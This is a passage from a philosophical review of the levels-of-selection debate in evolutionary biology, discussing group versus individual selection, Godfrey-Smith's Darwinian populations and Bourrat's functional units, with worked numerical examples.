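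Sober and Wilson replied in the same year with two objections. The first was that Kerr and Godfrey-Smith had misread *Unto Others* as saying that individual-level models of altruism can predict but cannot explain. Sober and Wilson denied holding that individual-level statements always fail to explain or always miss the causes. This narrows the disagreement, because they now needed to show only that such statements sometimes do. The equations don't settle whether groups are causes, so Sober and Wilson need other arguments to show that they are.

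Their second objection was that Kerr and Godfrey-Smith had divided the parameters unfairly. A believer in multilevel selection can use α and β as well as π and φ, so the comparison of αᵢ₊₁ with βᵢ and Uyenoyama and Feldman's definition of altruism are available to her as well as to the individualist.

This seems right about what a multilevel theorist is allowed to write down. When she says that altruists do worse within a group, she is already comparing αᵢ with βᵢ. But comparing αᵢ₊₁ with βᵢ fits her scheme less well. It compares an A in one group with a B in another, where the two have the same companions, so it is neither a comparison within a group nor a comparison of one group's output with another's. She can use it, but then she is treating companions as an individual's environment, which is what Kerr and Godfrey-Smith mean by the individualist perspective. Their advice to switch between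 perspectives therefore still holds despite the objection, although both perspectives can use the parameters.

### Neighbours without groups

The translation assumes that the population is divided into groups. Godfrey-Smith (2006), in *Local Interaction, Multilevel Selection, and Evolutionary Transitions*, argues that a particle-level description is the only proper one where there are no groups. He credits Maynard Smith's 2002 commentary on the earlier paper with an informal version of the argument.

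He compares two populations in which every individual affects the fitness of four others. In one, the individuals form separate groups of five. In the other, they sit on a large grid, and each interacts with the neighbours above, below, left and right. In both, the arrangement lasts only until the individuals reproduce, and their offspring then form a new one.

If we want to divide a population into groups without being arbitrary, some biological relation has to determine who belongs with whom. An obvious candidate is the relation of affecting someone's fitness. To produce separate groups, this relation must be what mathematicians call an equivalence relation, which has three properties:

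- Everyone has the relation to themselves (reflexivity).
- If *x* has it to *y*, then *y* has it to *x* (symmetry).
- If *x* has it to *y* and *y* has it to *z*, then *x* has it to *z* (transitivity).

In the population with groups of five, the relation has all three properties. On the grid it is not transitive, because my left-hand neighbour affects me and I affect my right-hand neighbour, but the two of them do not affect each other.

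Counting two individuals as members of the same group if a chain of neighbours connects them would not repair this. Such chains connect everyone on the grid, so there would be only one group and no selection between groups.

David Sloan Wilson sometimes treated each individual as the centre of its own group. On the grid, this gives overlapping, cross-shaped groups of five. There are then as many groups as individuals, and each individual's offspring count towards the output of five groups. Worse, an individual at the tip of a cross has four neighbours who affect its fitness, and three of them are outside that cross. Suppose a selfish individual has an altruist on every side. This group's productivity depends on individuals outside it, because the four altruists will do well if their other neighbours are altruists and badly if those neighbours are selfish. Godfrey-Smith allows that someone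 might produce correct formulas in this way, but the idea of competing groups that divide up the population would be lost.

Altruism can still evolve on a grid. Suppose each altruist gives up 1.5 offspring and gives each of its four neighbours 1 extra. If altruists cluster, so that on average an altruist has three altruistic neighbours and a selfish individual has one, altruists gain 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 offspring and selfish individuals gain 1. Altruists do better because they interact with altruists more often than selfish individuals do, and groups are only one way to bring this about. Godfrey-Smith thinks people often describe evolution on a grid as a victory of selection between groups over selection within them because they don't distinguish this correlation from the presence of groups.

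Others who work on the mathematics agree that group-level methods need distinct groups. Lion and colleagues say that the multilevel method applies only where such groups can be identified, whereas inclusive fitness can be used for populations that have only local clusters. Kramer and Meunier (2016), in *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution*, say that the usual way of dividing evolutionary change between levels requires each individual to belong to exactly one group. Samir Okasha disagrees with Godfrey-Smith about the grid, because he prefers a statistical method that works without group boundaries and thinks it detects a kind of group selection there too.

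Godfrey-Smith's argument seems sound against anyone who wants to apply π and φ to a grid, since nothing on the grid has an output of its own to share. It also limits how much about levels can be a matter of choice, because whether a population has separate groups, or something close to them, is a fact about who affects whom. A conventionalist can accept this and claim a free choice only where both descriptions are available, but she can't say that a group-level description is always available.

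Real populations are often somewhere in between. Godfrey-Smith does not insist on perfect boundaries and is willing to treat slightly overlapping groups as separate. Birch (2017), in *Kin Selection, Group Selection, and the Varieties of Population Structure*, likewise holds that kin selection and group selection differ by degree in population structure, even though the two methods are formally equivalent.

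Boundaries can also evolve. The ancestors of animals were single cells, some of which began to live in clumps that evolved into bodies. For some purposes we can now treat the cells of a body as one group, since belonging to the same body is an equivalence relation. But being next to another cell is not an equivalence relation, and this difference matters for explaining how bodies came to have specialized parts.

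A clump of genetically identical cells has little internal conflict, because its members have the same evolutionary interests. But a clump is most useful if its cells do different jobs, and Godfrey-Smith uses an idea from the biologist Carl Schlichting to explain how identical cells can do so. Identical cells share dispositions to develop differently in different conditions. Cells on the outside of a clump are exposed to the surrounding water, while cells in the middle are exposed mostly to the products of other cells, so some differences between them will appear without any new mutation. Natural selection can then turn these differences into a useful division of labour. We have to treat each cell's neighbours as its environment to explain how the differences begin, but we have to look at how well the whole clump does to explain why selection keeps the useful ones.

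## The realist case made by Sober, Wilson and Lloyd

Kerr and Godfrey-Smith's equations start from a population already divided into groups. Sober and David Sloan Wilson first had to say what makes some animals a group, because they claimed in *Unto Others* that selection among groups is a real process that biologists had overlooked. They defined a group as a set of individuals who influence one another's fitness with respect to a certain trait, but not the fitness of anyone outside the set.

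On this definition, an animal can belong to several groups at once. Suppose the birds in a flock of forty warn one another of hawks but preen one another only in pairs. The group is the flock for alarm calls and the pair for preening. A biologist who studies alarm calls by comparing pairs has the wrong group, and will miss most of the birds that a call saves.

The definition also counts two animals that meet once and fight over food as a group. Sterelny thought in 1996 that this was too broad. According to Robert Wilson (2003), in *Pluralism, Entwinement, and the Levels of Selection*, Sterelny accepted groups that are organized like organisms as real vehicles, but treated all other groups as part of the individual's environment. Sober and Wilson can answer that a group's make-up can affect how many young its members leave even if the group is unorganized or short-lived.

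### How averages can hide a conflict

One of their best examples is the sex ratio of certain insects. In some parasitic wasps, the young mate with one another inside the caterpillar where they hatched, and the daughters then fly off to find caterpillars of their own.

In an invented example, two mothers share each caterpillar and lay 20 eggs apiece. An "even" mother has 10 sons and 10 daughters, while a "biased" mother has 5 sons and 15 daughters. Each daughter mates with a random male from the same caterpillar and founds a family, and all families are the same size. A mother's success is the number of families founded by her daughters plus the number fathered by her sons.

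| Mothers in the caterpillar | Families from the whole brood | Success of an even mother | Success of a biased mother |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two even | 20 | 10 + 10 = 20 | |
| One of each | 25 | 10 + 16.7 = 26.7 | 15 + 8.3 = 23.3 |
| Two biased | 30 | | 15 + 15 = 30 |

In a mixed brood the even mother does better, because she has two thirds of the sons. But broods with more biased mothers produce more families. If the two types are equally common and share caterpillars at random, even mothers average 23.3 and biased mothers 26.7. The biased type therefore spreads, even though it does worse than the even type in every mixed brood.

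In 1966 Williams proposed the sex ratio as a test of group selection. Group selection should favour an excess of females, but he found none in the animals he considered. The next year Hamilton described many small insects and mites with such an excess. He explained it by the advantage to the individual mother, whose sons compete with one another for the same few mates, so extra sons are a waste. In 1992 Williams accepted that only selection among groups could favour the excess of females.

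Sober and Wilson accept kin selection, game theory and selfish-gene theory as legitimate ways of looking at populations with groups in them, and they do not say that explanations like Hamilton's are false. They object when people treat the success of these theories as evidence against group selection. They call this "a massive confusion between process and perspective". A common form of the confusion, which they call the averaging fallacy, is to average each type's success over all the groups, see that biased mothers come out ahead, and conclude that selection acted only on individuals. Anyone who uses this method will attribute whatever evolves to individual selection, because the type that spreads always has the higher average.

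Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. Whether individuals affect one another's fitness through a trait, and so form groups for that trait, is a fact about them.
2. One type can do better than the other within every mixed group.
3. Groups with more of the losing type can still have the greater output.
4. Either of these can happen without the other, so they are two processes and not one process under two descriptions.
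5. The same average fitnesses can result from both processes together or from one alone.
6. Therefore a model that contains only the averages can predict correctly and still leave out what selection did.

The wasps support the fourth step. If only one wasp laid eggs in each caterpillar, there would be no mixed broods in which the even type could do better, but a biased mother's brood would still produce 15 families against an even mother's 10. If instead the young flew off before mating, a mother's success would no longer depend on which wasps had shared her caterpillar, and the even type would spread. The fifth step is also right, since another species could have the same averages of 23.3 and 26.7 simply because one type lays more eggs.

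The argument succeeds against anyone who uses only averages. It does not refute Kerr and Godfrey-Smith, because their particle-level description keeps all four individual figures in the table (20, 26.7, 23.3 and 30), from which the output of the broods can be calculated. Sober and Wilson more or less conceded this in their 2002 reply. Their argument does show that a pluralist must keep those four figures and would be wrong to say that broods make no difference.

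In *The Evolution of Altruism*, Gildenhuys (2003) attacks Sober and Wilson's reading of their own model. They present it as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds inside every group reverses when the groups are combined. Gildenhuys denies that the model works that way, and offers an interpretation that follows the calculation and needs neither a force of group selection nor a value for group fitness. But the fact that a calculation can leave out a quantity is weak evidence about causes, because we can get the new frequencies either from the individual figures, without the column for whole broods, or from the output of the broods and each type's share of it, without writing down the individual figures.

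### What gene-level models borrow

Sober and Wilson mostly defend groups against individuals. In *Why the Gene Will Not Return*, Lloyd defends every higher level against the gene, and attacks four claims that she finds in Kitcher, Sterelny and Waters:

1. Once biologists recognize the gene-level account, the problem about units of selection disappears.
2. There are no targets of selection (interactors).
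3. Every selection process has an independent gene-level account of its causes.
4. There are no rational grounds for choosing between gene-level and higher-level accounts.

Most of Lloyd's paper concerns the third claim. She says that pluralists get their gene-level models by taking a finished higher-level model and renaming its parts, so that an interactor becomes part of the allele's environment. In the sickle-cell case, the fitnesses of the S allele beside A and beside another S are the fitnesses of the genotypes AS and SS. Lloyd accepts that modellers often borrow numbers from other models, but she objects that the pluralists would have no model at all without the higher-level one, because they have no method of their own for deciding which environments to distinguish. Sterelny and Kitcher even suggest dividing up an allele's environment using screening off, the test that Brandon had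 used to argue that selection acts on organisms.

The history of the *t* allele is a good test of this charge. By 1960 Lewontin and Leslie Dunn knew about the allele's advantage in sperm and the sterility of males with two copies. But a model that included both facts predicted more copies of *t* than wild mice had. House mice tend to breed in small groups, so they examined group extinction and found that it had a substantial effect. Lloyd asks how Waters, using his recipe for a gene-level account, would have known to include this group environment.

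Suppose a biologist knew that copies of *t* must do worse in some environment than her model predicts, and tried to find that environment without thinking about groups. She could sort the copies by the age of the mouse, its diet, its parasites and so on, until she noticed that copies in females leave no descendants when there is no fertile male around. This would be slow, but she would never have to assign a fitness to a group. She would still end up with a fact about the make-up of a group. So Lloyd is right that nobody can assign the allele's environments without knowing which collectives make a difference, but it does not follow that one must first describe those collectives as interactors.

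Geneticists can also tell that an allele has spread unusually fast before they know what it does, by comparing DNA from many people. This comparison shows only the allele's overall success, so they still have to study its carriers to learn why it spread.

A pluralist will say that none of this makes the gene-level account less true. A surveyor who cannot cross a river can calculate its width by measuring a line along one bank and two angles, and the width is as real as the line. Similarly, biologists may need to study sick children to find the fitness of S when it is paired with another S, but S may still be a cause of the sickness.

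Lloyd could agree about the river, because she objects to treating the gene-level numbers as a rival account of the causes, not to the numbers themselves. Scientists who adopt a model with different basic variables sometimes revise their view of the causes too, but they do so because the new variables capture something they have observed. The pluralists change the variables without adding any observation, and then treat whatever the fitness values are now attached to as the cause. This is a fair criticism of anyone who thinks that writing "fitness of S" is enough to make S a cause. But if observation does not favour the allele over the genotype, it does not favour the genotype either. Pluralists also have a better reason for calling S a cause, which is that replacing it changes the child's chance of survival.

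Lloyd has a second argument, which Lewontin gave her in a letter of January 2005. Suppose again that 20% of the alleles are S. With random mating, the average fitness of S is 0.84 and its frequency falls to 18.6%, as before. If relatives often marry, a copy of S might be paired with another S 40% of the time instead of 20%. Its average fitness would then be 0.68 and its frequency would fall to about 15.7%. To know which will happen, a biologist needs the genotype frequencies, which are how often each pair of alleles occurs. She could measure the average fitness of S again in every generation, but then she would have a new model each time and could predict nothing. Lewontin concluded that nobody can represent selection over time at the level of the allele alone.

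This argument seems to prove less than Lloyd thinks. It rules out a model that contains only allele frequencies and average fitnesses. But how often S is paired with another S is a fact about the surroundings of S, and a gene-level biologist may record it as such. The genotype model has a similar gap, as Lloyd points out. Genotypes break up in every generation, so a biologist who uses them also has to know how alleles are passed into sperm and eggs. If needing information from another level makes a model derivative, the genotype model is derivative too.

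Lloyd takes this mutual dependence as support for what she calls a stronger form of pluralism, in which an adequate account needs descriptions of several levels together. This differs greatly from the view that one may choose among them. In a footnote, however, she accepts Waters's conclusion that accounts at different levels can correctly describe the causes of one process, but only for the "extended phenotype" cases, which would include the spider's web. She thinks such cases are a small minority. But if they exist at all, one process can in principle have two correct causal descriptions, so her case against the pluralists has to rest on the details of each example.

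### Parts that do not compete

A sceptic about groups can reverse the argument from dependence by replying that, although gene-level models may need facts about groups, groups need their members in order to exist. Philosophers say that a whole supervenes on its parts, meaning that it cannot differ unless some of the parts, or their arrangement, differ. The 25 families from a mixed brood of wasps, for example, are the families that the two mothers' daughters start. Two horses can pull a cart in opposite directions because neither horse is made of the other, but Bourrat argues that supervenience prevents the parts from being independent of the whole. He is therefore suspicious of the claim that selection can go in opposite directions at two levels.

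The suspicion is reasonable if "opposed processes" means two separate forces, but Sober and Wilson need only a weaker claim. Both comparisons count the same births, one between mothers in the same brood and the other between broods. Changing when the wasps mate, or how many mothers share a caterpillar, can remove the difference in one comparison and leave the difference in the other.

The philosopher Samir Okasha gives a more general reply. A group's properties may depend on processes among its members without those processes being selection. A deer's speed depends on its muscle cells, which contract and use up oxygen, but these cells are not competing to leave more daughter cells, as cells in a tumour do. So when a wolf catches the slowest deer, the cause is not selection among cells. Likewise, the defence of a honeybee colony depends on the nerves and muscles of its workers, but workers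 that sting do not leave more offspring than workers that hold back, so selection among colonies is not selection among bees. Anyone who thinks that selection acts on whole deer already accepts this reasoning about cells and organisms.

In some cases, selection really does also act only at the lower level. Okasha's *Emergence, hierarchy and top-down causation in evolutionary biology* (2011) distinguishes true selection at a higher level from selection that acts solely at a lower level but has effects at higher ones. Williams's herd of fast deer is an example of the second kind, because the herd does well only in the sense that each deer in it does.

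Some writers have tried to separate the two by appealing to emergence. On their view, selection is higher-level only if the group has a trait that is more than a sum or average of its members' traits. This seems to be the wrong test. When two wasp mothers share a brood, the number of daughters is just a sum, but each mother's success depends on what the other contributes. In the herd, by contrast, a deer's chances depend only on its own speed, if we ignore the possibility that a wolf will take a slower neighbour instead.

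### Levels too entwined to separate

All these arguments assume that we can tell the levels apart, but Robert Wilson doubts that we always can. He agrees with conventionalists that in some cases no fact settles whether selection acted on individuals or on groups, but he thinks this is because of the biology, not because one model can be translated into another.

He still distrusts the translation because it measures a group's output only by counting individuals. Suppose a group of 10 leaves 30 young. They might form three groups of 10, or they might stay together as one group of 30 that is too large for its food supply. The output is 30 either way, but the single large group has worse prospects. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith could include this difference in the rule for how the next groups form, so the example does not show that their equations are false, only that they can leave out something that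 matters about groups.

Robert Wilson's example of entwinement is an imaginary animal that lives in nests. Large individuals keep invaders out by blocking holes in the nest. They also eat more, so a nest does best with a certain proportion of them. An animal can grow large only in a secure nest, where the division of labour leaves more of its nestmates free to forage. Within a nest where large individuals are scarce, selection favours being large. Among nests, it favours those that are hard to invade, which are also those with about the right proportion of large individuals. Each process strengthens the other. Robert Wilson compares them to two winds that have merged into a gale, and he thinks that neither makes a contribution that we could isolate.

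He finds the same thing in real experiments. Starting in the 1970s, Michael Wade bred flour beetles by choosing whole groups whose numbers grew fastest, and showed that selection among groups can have much larger effects than selection among individuals. But how fast a group grows depends on how often its members eat one another, so faster growth came with less cannibalism.

Wade's beetle experiment seems to count against Robert Wilson's conclusion, because levels of selection can be separable even when traits are not. Two traits changed together in the experiment, and it may not be possible to tell from the results which one was selected. But Wade chose groups rather than individual beetles, so he was clearly selecting at the group level.

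The nests are a harder case. When two causes reinforce each other, there may be no answer to how much each contributed, just as there is no answer to how much of a rectangle's area is due to its length. But we can still find out that both length and width matter by changing one at a time. Similarly, a biologist could plug the holes in some nests with clay and see whether being large is still an advantage. Robert Wilson objects that such interventions alter the relationships we wanted to learn about, but this is true of most experiments. Pushing a barometer's needle down also breaks its usual connection with air pressure, and that is how we learn that the needle does not cause storms.

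So entwinement is a better reason to doubt that we can work out how much each level contributed than to doubt that both were involved. It also applies mainly where selection at the two levels acts in the same direction. In the wasps and in the altruism table it acts in opposite directions, so we can tell the levels apart. Robert Wilson himself treats entwinement as a matter of degree. He thinks biologists can roughly estimate what individuals and groups each contribute when it is very loose, but he can see the appeal of saying that the models differ only in convenience when it is very tight.

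## Graded criteria and functional units as alternatives to convention

Robert Wilson allows that levels can be more or less entwined. Godfrey-Smith goes further and treats almost everything about selection as a matter of degree. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), he replaces the question "is this a unit of selection?" with several questions about how far a thing has the features that selection needs. Bourrat keeps the yes-or-no question but proposes a test for which groupings of particles are real. Godfrey-Smith and Bourrat both accept that one can translate between particle-level and collective-level descriptions, using equations that Godfrey-Smith helped to write, but they deny that the translation leaves everything else to our choice.

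### Minimal and paradigm populations

Godfrey-Smith calls each member of a Darwinian population (a collection that can evolve by natural selection) a Darwinian individual. In a review of Godfrey-Smith's book, Burian points out that a thing therefore counts as a Darwinian individual because it belongs to such a population.

A minimal case meets Lewontin's conditions and perhaps nothing more. In a paradigm case, selection can also build complicated adaptations such as eyes. In a marginal case, it is doubtful whether even Lewontin's conditions hold, for instance because we can't tell whether the members reproduce.

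Dennett, Sterelny and colleagues (2011), in *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*, a symposium on the book with replies by Godfrey-Smith, go through the five parameters that separate paradigm cases from the others:

| Parameter | What a high value means | An example of a low value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fidelity of heredity (*H*) | Offspring closely resemble their parents | Foals whose stripes have little to do with their parents' stripes |
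| Abundance of variation (*V*) | The members differ in many ways | A field of cuttings from one plant |
| Competition (α) | One member's success reduces the success of others | Bacteria with more broth than they can use |
| Continuity (*C*) | A small change in a trait makes a small change in fitness | A trait that works like a combination lock, where one wrong digit ruins everything |
| Dependence on intrinsic character (*S*) | Members succeed because of what they themselves are like | Animals that differ only in whether lightning strikes them |

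(This α has nothing to do with the αᵢ of the translation equations.)

The two strains of bacteria in the broth are a minimal population but not a paradigm one, because neither strain limits the other's growth.

If *H* is very low, an advantage disappears before selection can add another to it. Perfect copying would be no better, since it would produce no new variants. If *C* is low, there may be no path of small improvements from a simple eye to a good one. A low *S* also limits evolution. Suppose some possums happen to be born in a good valley and leave more young, which settle nearby. Location then varies, affects reproduction and passes from parent to offspring, so the population shifts towards the good valleys. But Godfrey-Smith thinks little else can evolve this way, because the possums themselves don't improve.

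### Four collectives compared

The five parameters apply to any population, including one made up of collectives, but we first have to know whether the collectives reproduce. When a herd of buffalo grows and splits in two, has the herd reproduced, or have only the buffalo? Godfrey-Smith asks why, if we say only the buffalo have, we don't also say that making a new human being is just a lot of cells reproducing in a certain arrangement.

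He answers with three more parameters. The bottleneck (*B*) is the narrowing between one generation of collectives and the next, which is greatest when a new collective starts from a single cell. Germ line (*G*) refers to reproductive specialization, where some parts can give rise to new collectives and others can't. Integration (*I*) is how far the parts depend on one another and work as a whole.

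Slime moulds fall between a herd and a human being. The amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum* lives in the soil as separate cells while food is plentiful. When food runs short, up to hundreds of thousands of cells join into a slug, which crawls to a suitable place and turns into a stalk topped with spores. Godfrey-Smith puts human beings in the corner where all three parameters are high. The other rows here are rough estimates:

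| | Bottleneck | Germ line | Integration |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human being | High: one fertilized egg | High: sex cells come from a separate line of cells | High |
| Oak | High: an acorn also comes from one fertilized egg | Low: every branch can make acorns | Medium: the branches share a trunk but can lose one another |
| Slime mould | Low: a crowd of separate cells | Medium: some cells become spores and others die in the stalk | Medium: the slug moves as one, but not for long |
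| Buffalo herd | Low: a new herd is a large piece of an old one | Low: most adults can breed | Low |

Given the table, it is hard to see what we would gain by ruling that the slime mould is or is not a unit. It resembles a human being in that some of its cells give up reproduction, and it resembles a herd in how it starts. Godfrey-Smith (2018), in *Philosophy of Biology*, gives a similar case. Some sea anemones form mats with breeding members and "warriors" that fight other colonies, but each anemone interacts only with those near it.

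The same organism can also score differently depending on how it reproduces. A grapevine passes through a one-celled bottleneck when it grows from a seed but not when it grows from a cutting. Pinot meunier, a champagne grape, has a mutation in the outermost layer of its growing tips. Growers have propagated it from cuttings for hundreds of years, and each cutting includes both the mutant layer and the layers underneath. A cell in the outer layer of a French vine is therefore more closely related to the outer-layer cells of a vine in New Zealand than to the cell beneath it.

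### How a collective limits evolution among its parts

A human body is a population of genetically varied cells. Godfrey-Smith estimates that each division adds about 1.8 point mutations (changes to a single letter of the DNA). Two cells whose common ancestor lived 40 divisions ago therefore differ in about 2 × 40 × 1.8 = 144 places. Most of these differences have no effect, but a few change how fast a cell divides, and its daughter cells inherit them. The cells of a body therefore meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. When selection among them does occur, it usually produces tumours.

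Selection among the cells within a body seldom gets far, and Godfrey-Smith thinks this is because collectives "de-Darwinize" their parts. As cells became parts of bodies, their populations moved from the paradigm end of his scale of Darwinian populations towards the marginal end. The single-cell bottleneck and the germ line both contributed to this shift.

A bottleneck turns most of the variation within clumps of cells into variation between them. For example, a clump might contain 10% cheats, which do no work for the clump and leave twice as many daughter cells as the rest. If each new clump starts from a large sample of an old one, the share of cheats rises to about 18%, 31% and 47% over the next three generations. If each new clump instead starts from a single cell, it consists entirely of cheats or entirely of workers, apart from new mutations. The cheats then have no workers to exploit,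 and cheating dies out if clumps without workers do badly.

A germ line limits selection among a body's cells even when those cells vary. A liver cell that divides faster than its neighbours may fill the liver with its descendants, but none of them will become sperm or eggs. Whether a cell ends up in the germ line depends largely on where it was in the embryo, so *S* is low for the cells of a body, much as it was for the possums. Rivas-Santisteban and Poyatos, in *Soma as transmission control in multicellular evolution*, ask why lineages produce so many cells that have almost no chance of contributing to later generations, and model these cells as a way of controlling what gets passed on. An oak has much less of this protection, since a mutation in a growing tip can end up in that branch's acorns.

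The change from free-living cells to multicellular bodies is a problem for the view that levels are purely conventional. We can describe both stages at the level of the cell, but we will have to record that free-living cells could out-reproduce their neighbours for generation after generation and that cells in bodies mostly can't. That difference does not depend on how we describe it.

### Doubts about genes as individuals and as agents

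Sterelny and Kitcher argued that a gene-level description is nearly always available. Godfrey-Smith thinks that even if they are right, genes are mostly marginal Darwinian individuals, because it is unclear where one gene ends and the next begins. For Williams and Dawkins, a gene is roughly any stretch of DNA on which selection acts much faster than mutation and crossing-over (the swapping of pieces between paired chromosomes) can break it up. Genes in this sense overlap and sit inside one another, and a change in the environment can immediately create some and abolish others. We can count the chromosomes in a human population, but there are too many ways to count the genes.

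The biologist David Queller suggests in the symposium that the individuals should be single letters of DNA, with a separate population for each place in the genome where the letter varies. This gives clear boundaries, but Godfrey-Smith replies that it has serious drawbacks. Such an individual can only be an A, C, G or T, so nothing new can appear once all four exist. Hardly any small changes are possible, so *C* has almost no meaning. A letter's success also depends mostly on the letters around it, which lowers *S*. Larger genes do better on these parameters but bring back the problem of counting.

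Queller's other objection is harder to answer. Godfrey-Smith accepts that selection acts on selfish genetic elements such as *t*, which spread at the organism's expense. But they score about the same as ordinary genes, so the scores can't be his reason for treating them differently. Godfrey-Smith admits that this is a problem, but answers that driving elements are often large blocks that crossing-over can't break up, which gives them clearer boundaries than most genes have. This helps with some selfish elements, but he would have to check each one, and he may have to exclude a few or include some ordinary genes.

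He also objects to treating genes as agents with goals, but Queller finds the habit useful because it is quick. By weighting offspring by relatedness, as Hamilton did, Queller can see at once that selection will not favour an allele that gives a full sibling one extra offspring but leaves a half-sibling with three fewer, because half of one is less than a quarter of three.

Godfrey-Smith accepts the arithmetic but objects to the further idea that every adaptation must benefit some lasting thing. He uses a model by Jeff Fletcher and Michael Doebeli to show how this idea can mislead. Alleles A and B, at different places in the genome, each make an organism release a useful chemical at some cost to itself. An organism with both alleles dies. If carriers of A live beside carriers of B, and free-riders live beside other free-riders, both alleles can spread, even though the help from A never reaches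 another carrier of A. Someone looking for a selfish gene that benefits from the help it causes would not find one and might wrongly predict that the altruists will die out.

Dennett complains that the book has no examples of biologists who were misled by thinking in terms of agents. Godfrey-Smith concedes that he has not compared the successes and failures of this way of thinking. His example therefore shows that talk of agents is unnecessary and could mislead, but such talk may do no harm to biologists who check it against a proper model.

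### Bourrat's functional units

Conventionalism is harder to accept if it lets us choose arbitrary parts of organisms as levels of selection, and not only zebras or their cells. Bourrat points out that Lewontin's conditions apply just as well to half-zebras or to three-quarters of a cell. The left half of a stripy zebra leaves more left halves than the left half of a plain one, and those halves inherit its stripes. If meeting these conditions were enough to make a level of selection, half-zebras would make up a level too.

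His second worry is that if it were only a matter of description whether bodies are units of selection, biologists would have no event to explain when they ask how single cells gave rise to such units. A conventionalist can reply that cells really did begin to stick together and divide up the work, whatever we call the result. That seems right, but the conventionalist then concedes that some facts about boundaries do not depend on our choice, and Bourrat wants to capture those facts.

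Bourrat thinks that a real level consists of functional units. This is his version of Hull's interactor, which he finds too vague. He borrows a distinction from the philosopher William Wimsatt between wholes that are mere aggregates and wholes whose parts make a difference to one another. His test for a given trait has two steps:

1. Measure each particle on its own, in otherwise unchanged conditions, and average the results. If the particles have the same average when they are together, they do not interact, and the collective is an aggregate.
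2. Compare collectives whose members have the same values when measured alone. If these collectives differ in the trait although the rest of the environment is the same, the boundary is in the wrong place.

Bacteria in a film are a good illustration because they can resist antibiotics far better than they could alone. In an invented case, bacteria of two types, A and B, live in pairs. Alone, an A survives a dose of up to 2 and a B survives a dose of up to 1. An A raises the dose its partner can survive by 2, and a B raises it by 1.

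| Where the biologist draws the boundary | Average dose alone | Average dose in place |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Around a real pair of A's | 2 | 4 |
| Around a real pair of one A and one B | 1.5 | 3 |
| Around a real pair of B's | 1 | 2 |
| Around an A from an AA pair and a B from an AB pair | 1.5 | 3.5 |
| Around an A from an AB pair and a B from a BB pair | 1.5 | 2.5 |

Every row passes the first step, because the bacteria do better in place than alone. The two false pairs, though, have the same make-up but different results, because each bacterium gets help from a partner outside the boundary. The real pairs of one A and one B always average 3.

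Williams's herd of fast deer fails the first step, because each deer is as fast alone as it is in the herd. The cross-shaped groups on Godfrey-Smith's grid fail the second, because they depend on neighbours outside the cross. Half-zebras fail the second step too, but we would have to intervene on a zebra to find this out. If we lamed its right half, the left half would slow down although nothing in it had changed. Waters needed a reason to rule out half-deer as a level of selection, and this is a better one than he had.

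It is often impossible to measure a particle alone (a zebra's cell, for example, would die), so Bourrat suggests using the closest available substitute. Biologists have compared the cells of multicellular algae with related single-celled algae, and they have compared laboratory strains of bacteria that evolved under selection on groups with their ancestors.

He then uses the test to separate selection at the two levels. A particle's trait in its collective is the value it would have alone plus whatever its companions add. Selection on differences in the first part is particle-level, and selection on differences in the second is collective-level. He assumes for simplicity that the two parts are independent, which is true in the example if the bacteria pair at random. But if A's tend to pair with A's, the bacteria that are strongest alone also get the most help, so their success reflects both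 parts. This is a serious limitation, because altruism usually needs such pairing to spread.

### Where convention might return

Someone has to choose Godfrey-Smith's parameters, and the choice is controversial. Sterelny objects to *S*, which measures how far differences in reproductive success depend on intrinsic features. A beaver in a deep, secure lodge has no intrinsic advantage over one in a poor lodge, but such differences have long shaped beaver evolution. *Defining Paradigm Darwinian Populations* (2022) defends competition as a core feature of paradigm populations and adds another, exchangeability.

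These disagreements seem to be about facts rather than convention. Godfrey-Smith includes *S* because he believes selection builds little where *S* is low, and the beavers are evidence against that belief. Given that we want to know where complex adaptations come from, we can be wrong about which parameters matter.

Sterelny raises a related objection about a Central American acacia that grows hollow structures for ants, which guard the tree in return. The tree and its ants are clearly adapted to each other, yet the pair scores badly as a Darwinian individual because the trees and ants reproduce separately. Godfrey-Smith replies that selection shaped two populations, each of which was part of the other's environment. This explains the adaptation without treating the pair as a unit, but it also means that a low score does not show that selection had little to do with how something came to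 be.

Weighting the parameters is more of a problem. An oak has a better bottleneck than a slime mould but no germ line, so it is unclear whether the oak is more of a unit. Godfrey-Smith has no formula for combining the scores and does not seem to want one. Clarke (2013) offers a way to compare them. She defines biological individuals by mechanisms that play two roles: policing, which limits selection among a thing's parts, and demarcation, which allows selection between the thing and others like it. A bottleneck and a germ line are then different means to the same ends, and we can ask how well each one works in a given species. The answer might be hard to find, but it would not be a matter of convention.

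Even a perfect score on Godfrey-Smith's parameters might not settle whether selection is acting on a given set of entities. Prieto complained in 2025 that writers on evolutionary individuality tend to confuse it with evolvability, the capacity for further evolution, and the parameters mostly measure that capacity. A low score for the cells of a worker ant means that selection among them won't achieve much, but it may still be happening now. *Bivalent Selection and Graded Darwinian Individuality* discusses the puzzle of how being a unit of selection could come in degrees. The puzzle seems less serious if we separate whether selection is happening from how much it can build. How much it can build is obviously a matter of degree, whether or not there is a sharp line between selection and its absence.

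Bourrat's test depends less on anyone's purposes, but it is strict. Real bacteria leak chemicals and herds lose members to other herds, so two groups with the same make-up will never match exactly, and someone has to decide how much difference to tolerate. Lloyd objects instead to his earlier criticism of statistical methods for finding units. In a note to her entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she replies that such methods were never supposed to pick out the relevant populations and that scientists have to apply them intelligently. Bourrat could agree and say that he is trying to spell out what that involves.

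*What are the ‘levels’ in levels of selection?*, which Prieto cites as a 2025 paper by Eronen and Ramsey, requires only that particles are nested in collectives and that both separately undergo selection. It leaves aside what a level of organization is. This avoids some needless argument, but most of the disagreement between pluralists and realists is about whether particles and collectives undergo selection separately.

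A pluralist could also object to Bourrat's last step. She can accept every number in the table of bacteria, and agree that the real pairs have boundaries that the false pairs lack, but still count a partner's help as part of each bacterium's environment. The test shows that there is a pair and that its members affect each other, but calling that effect "selection on the pair" is a further step. Bourrat himself allows that a particle-level description remains available. Godfrey-Smith would also hesitate, because if the pairs break up in every generation and never give rise to new pairs, they don't reproduce. For him, they are then no more a unit of selection than the bobtail squid and its bacteria are.

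## Two kinds of multilevel selection and how far the equivalence reaches

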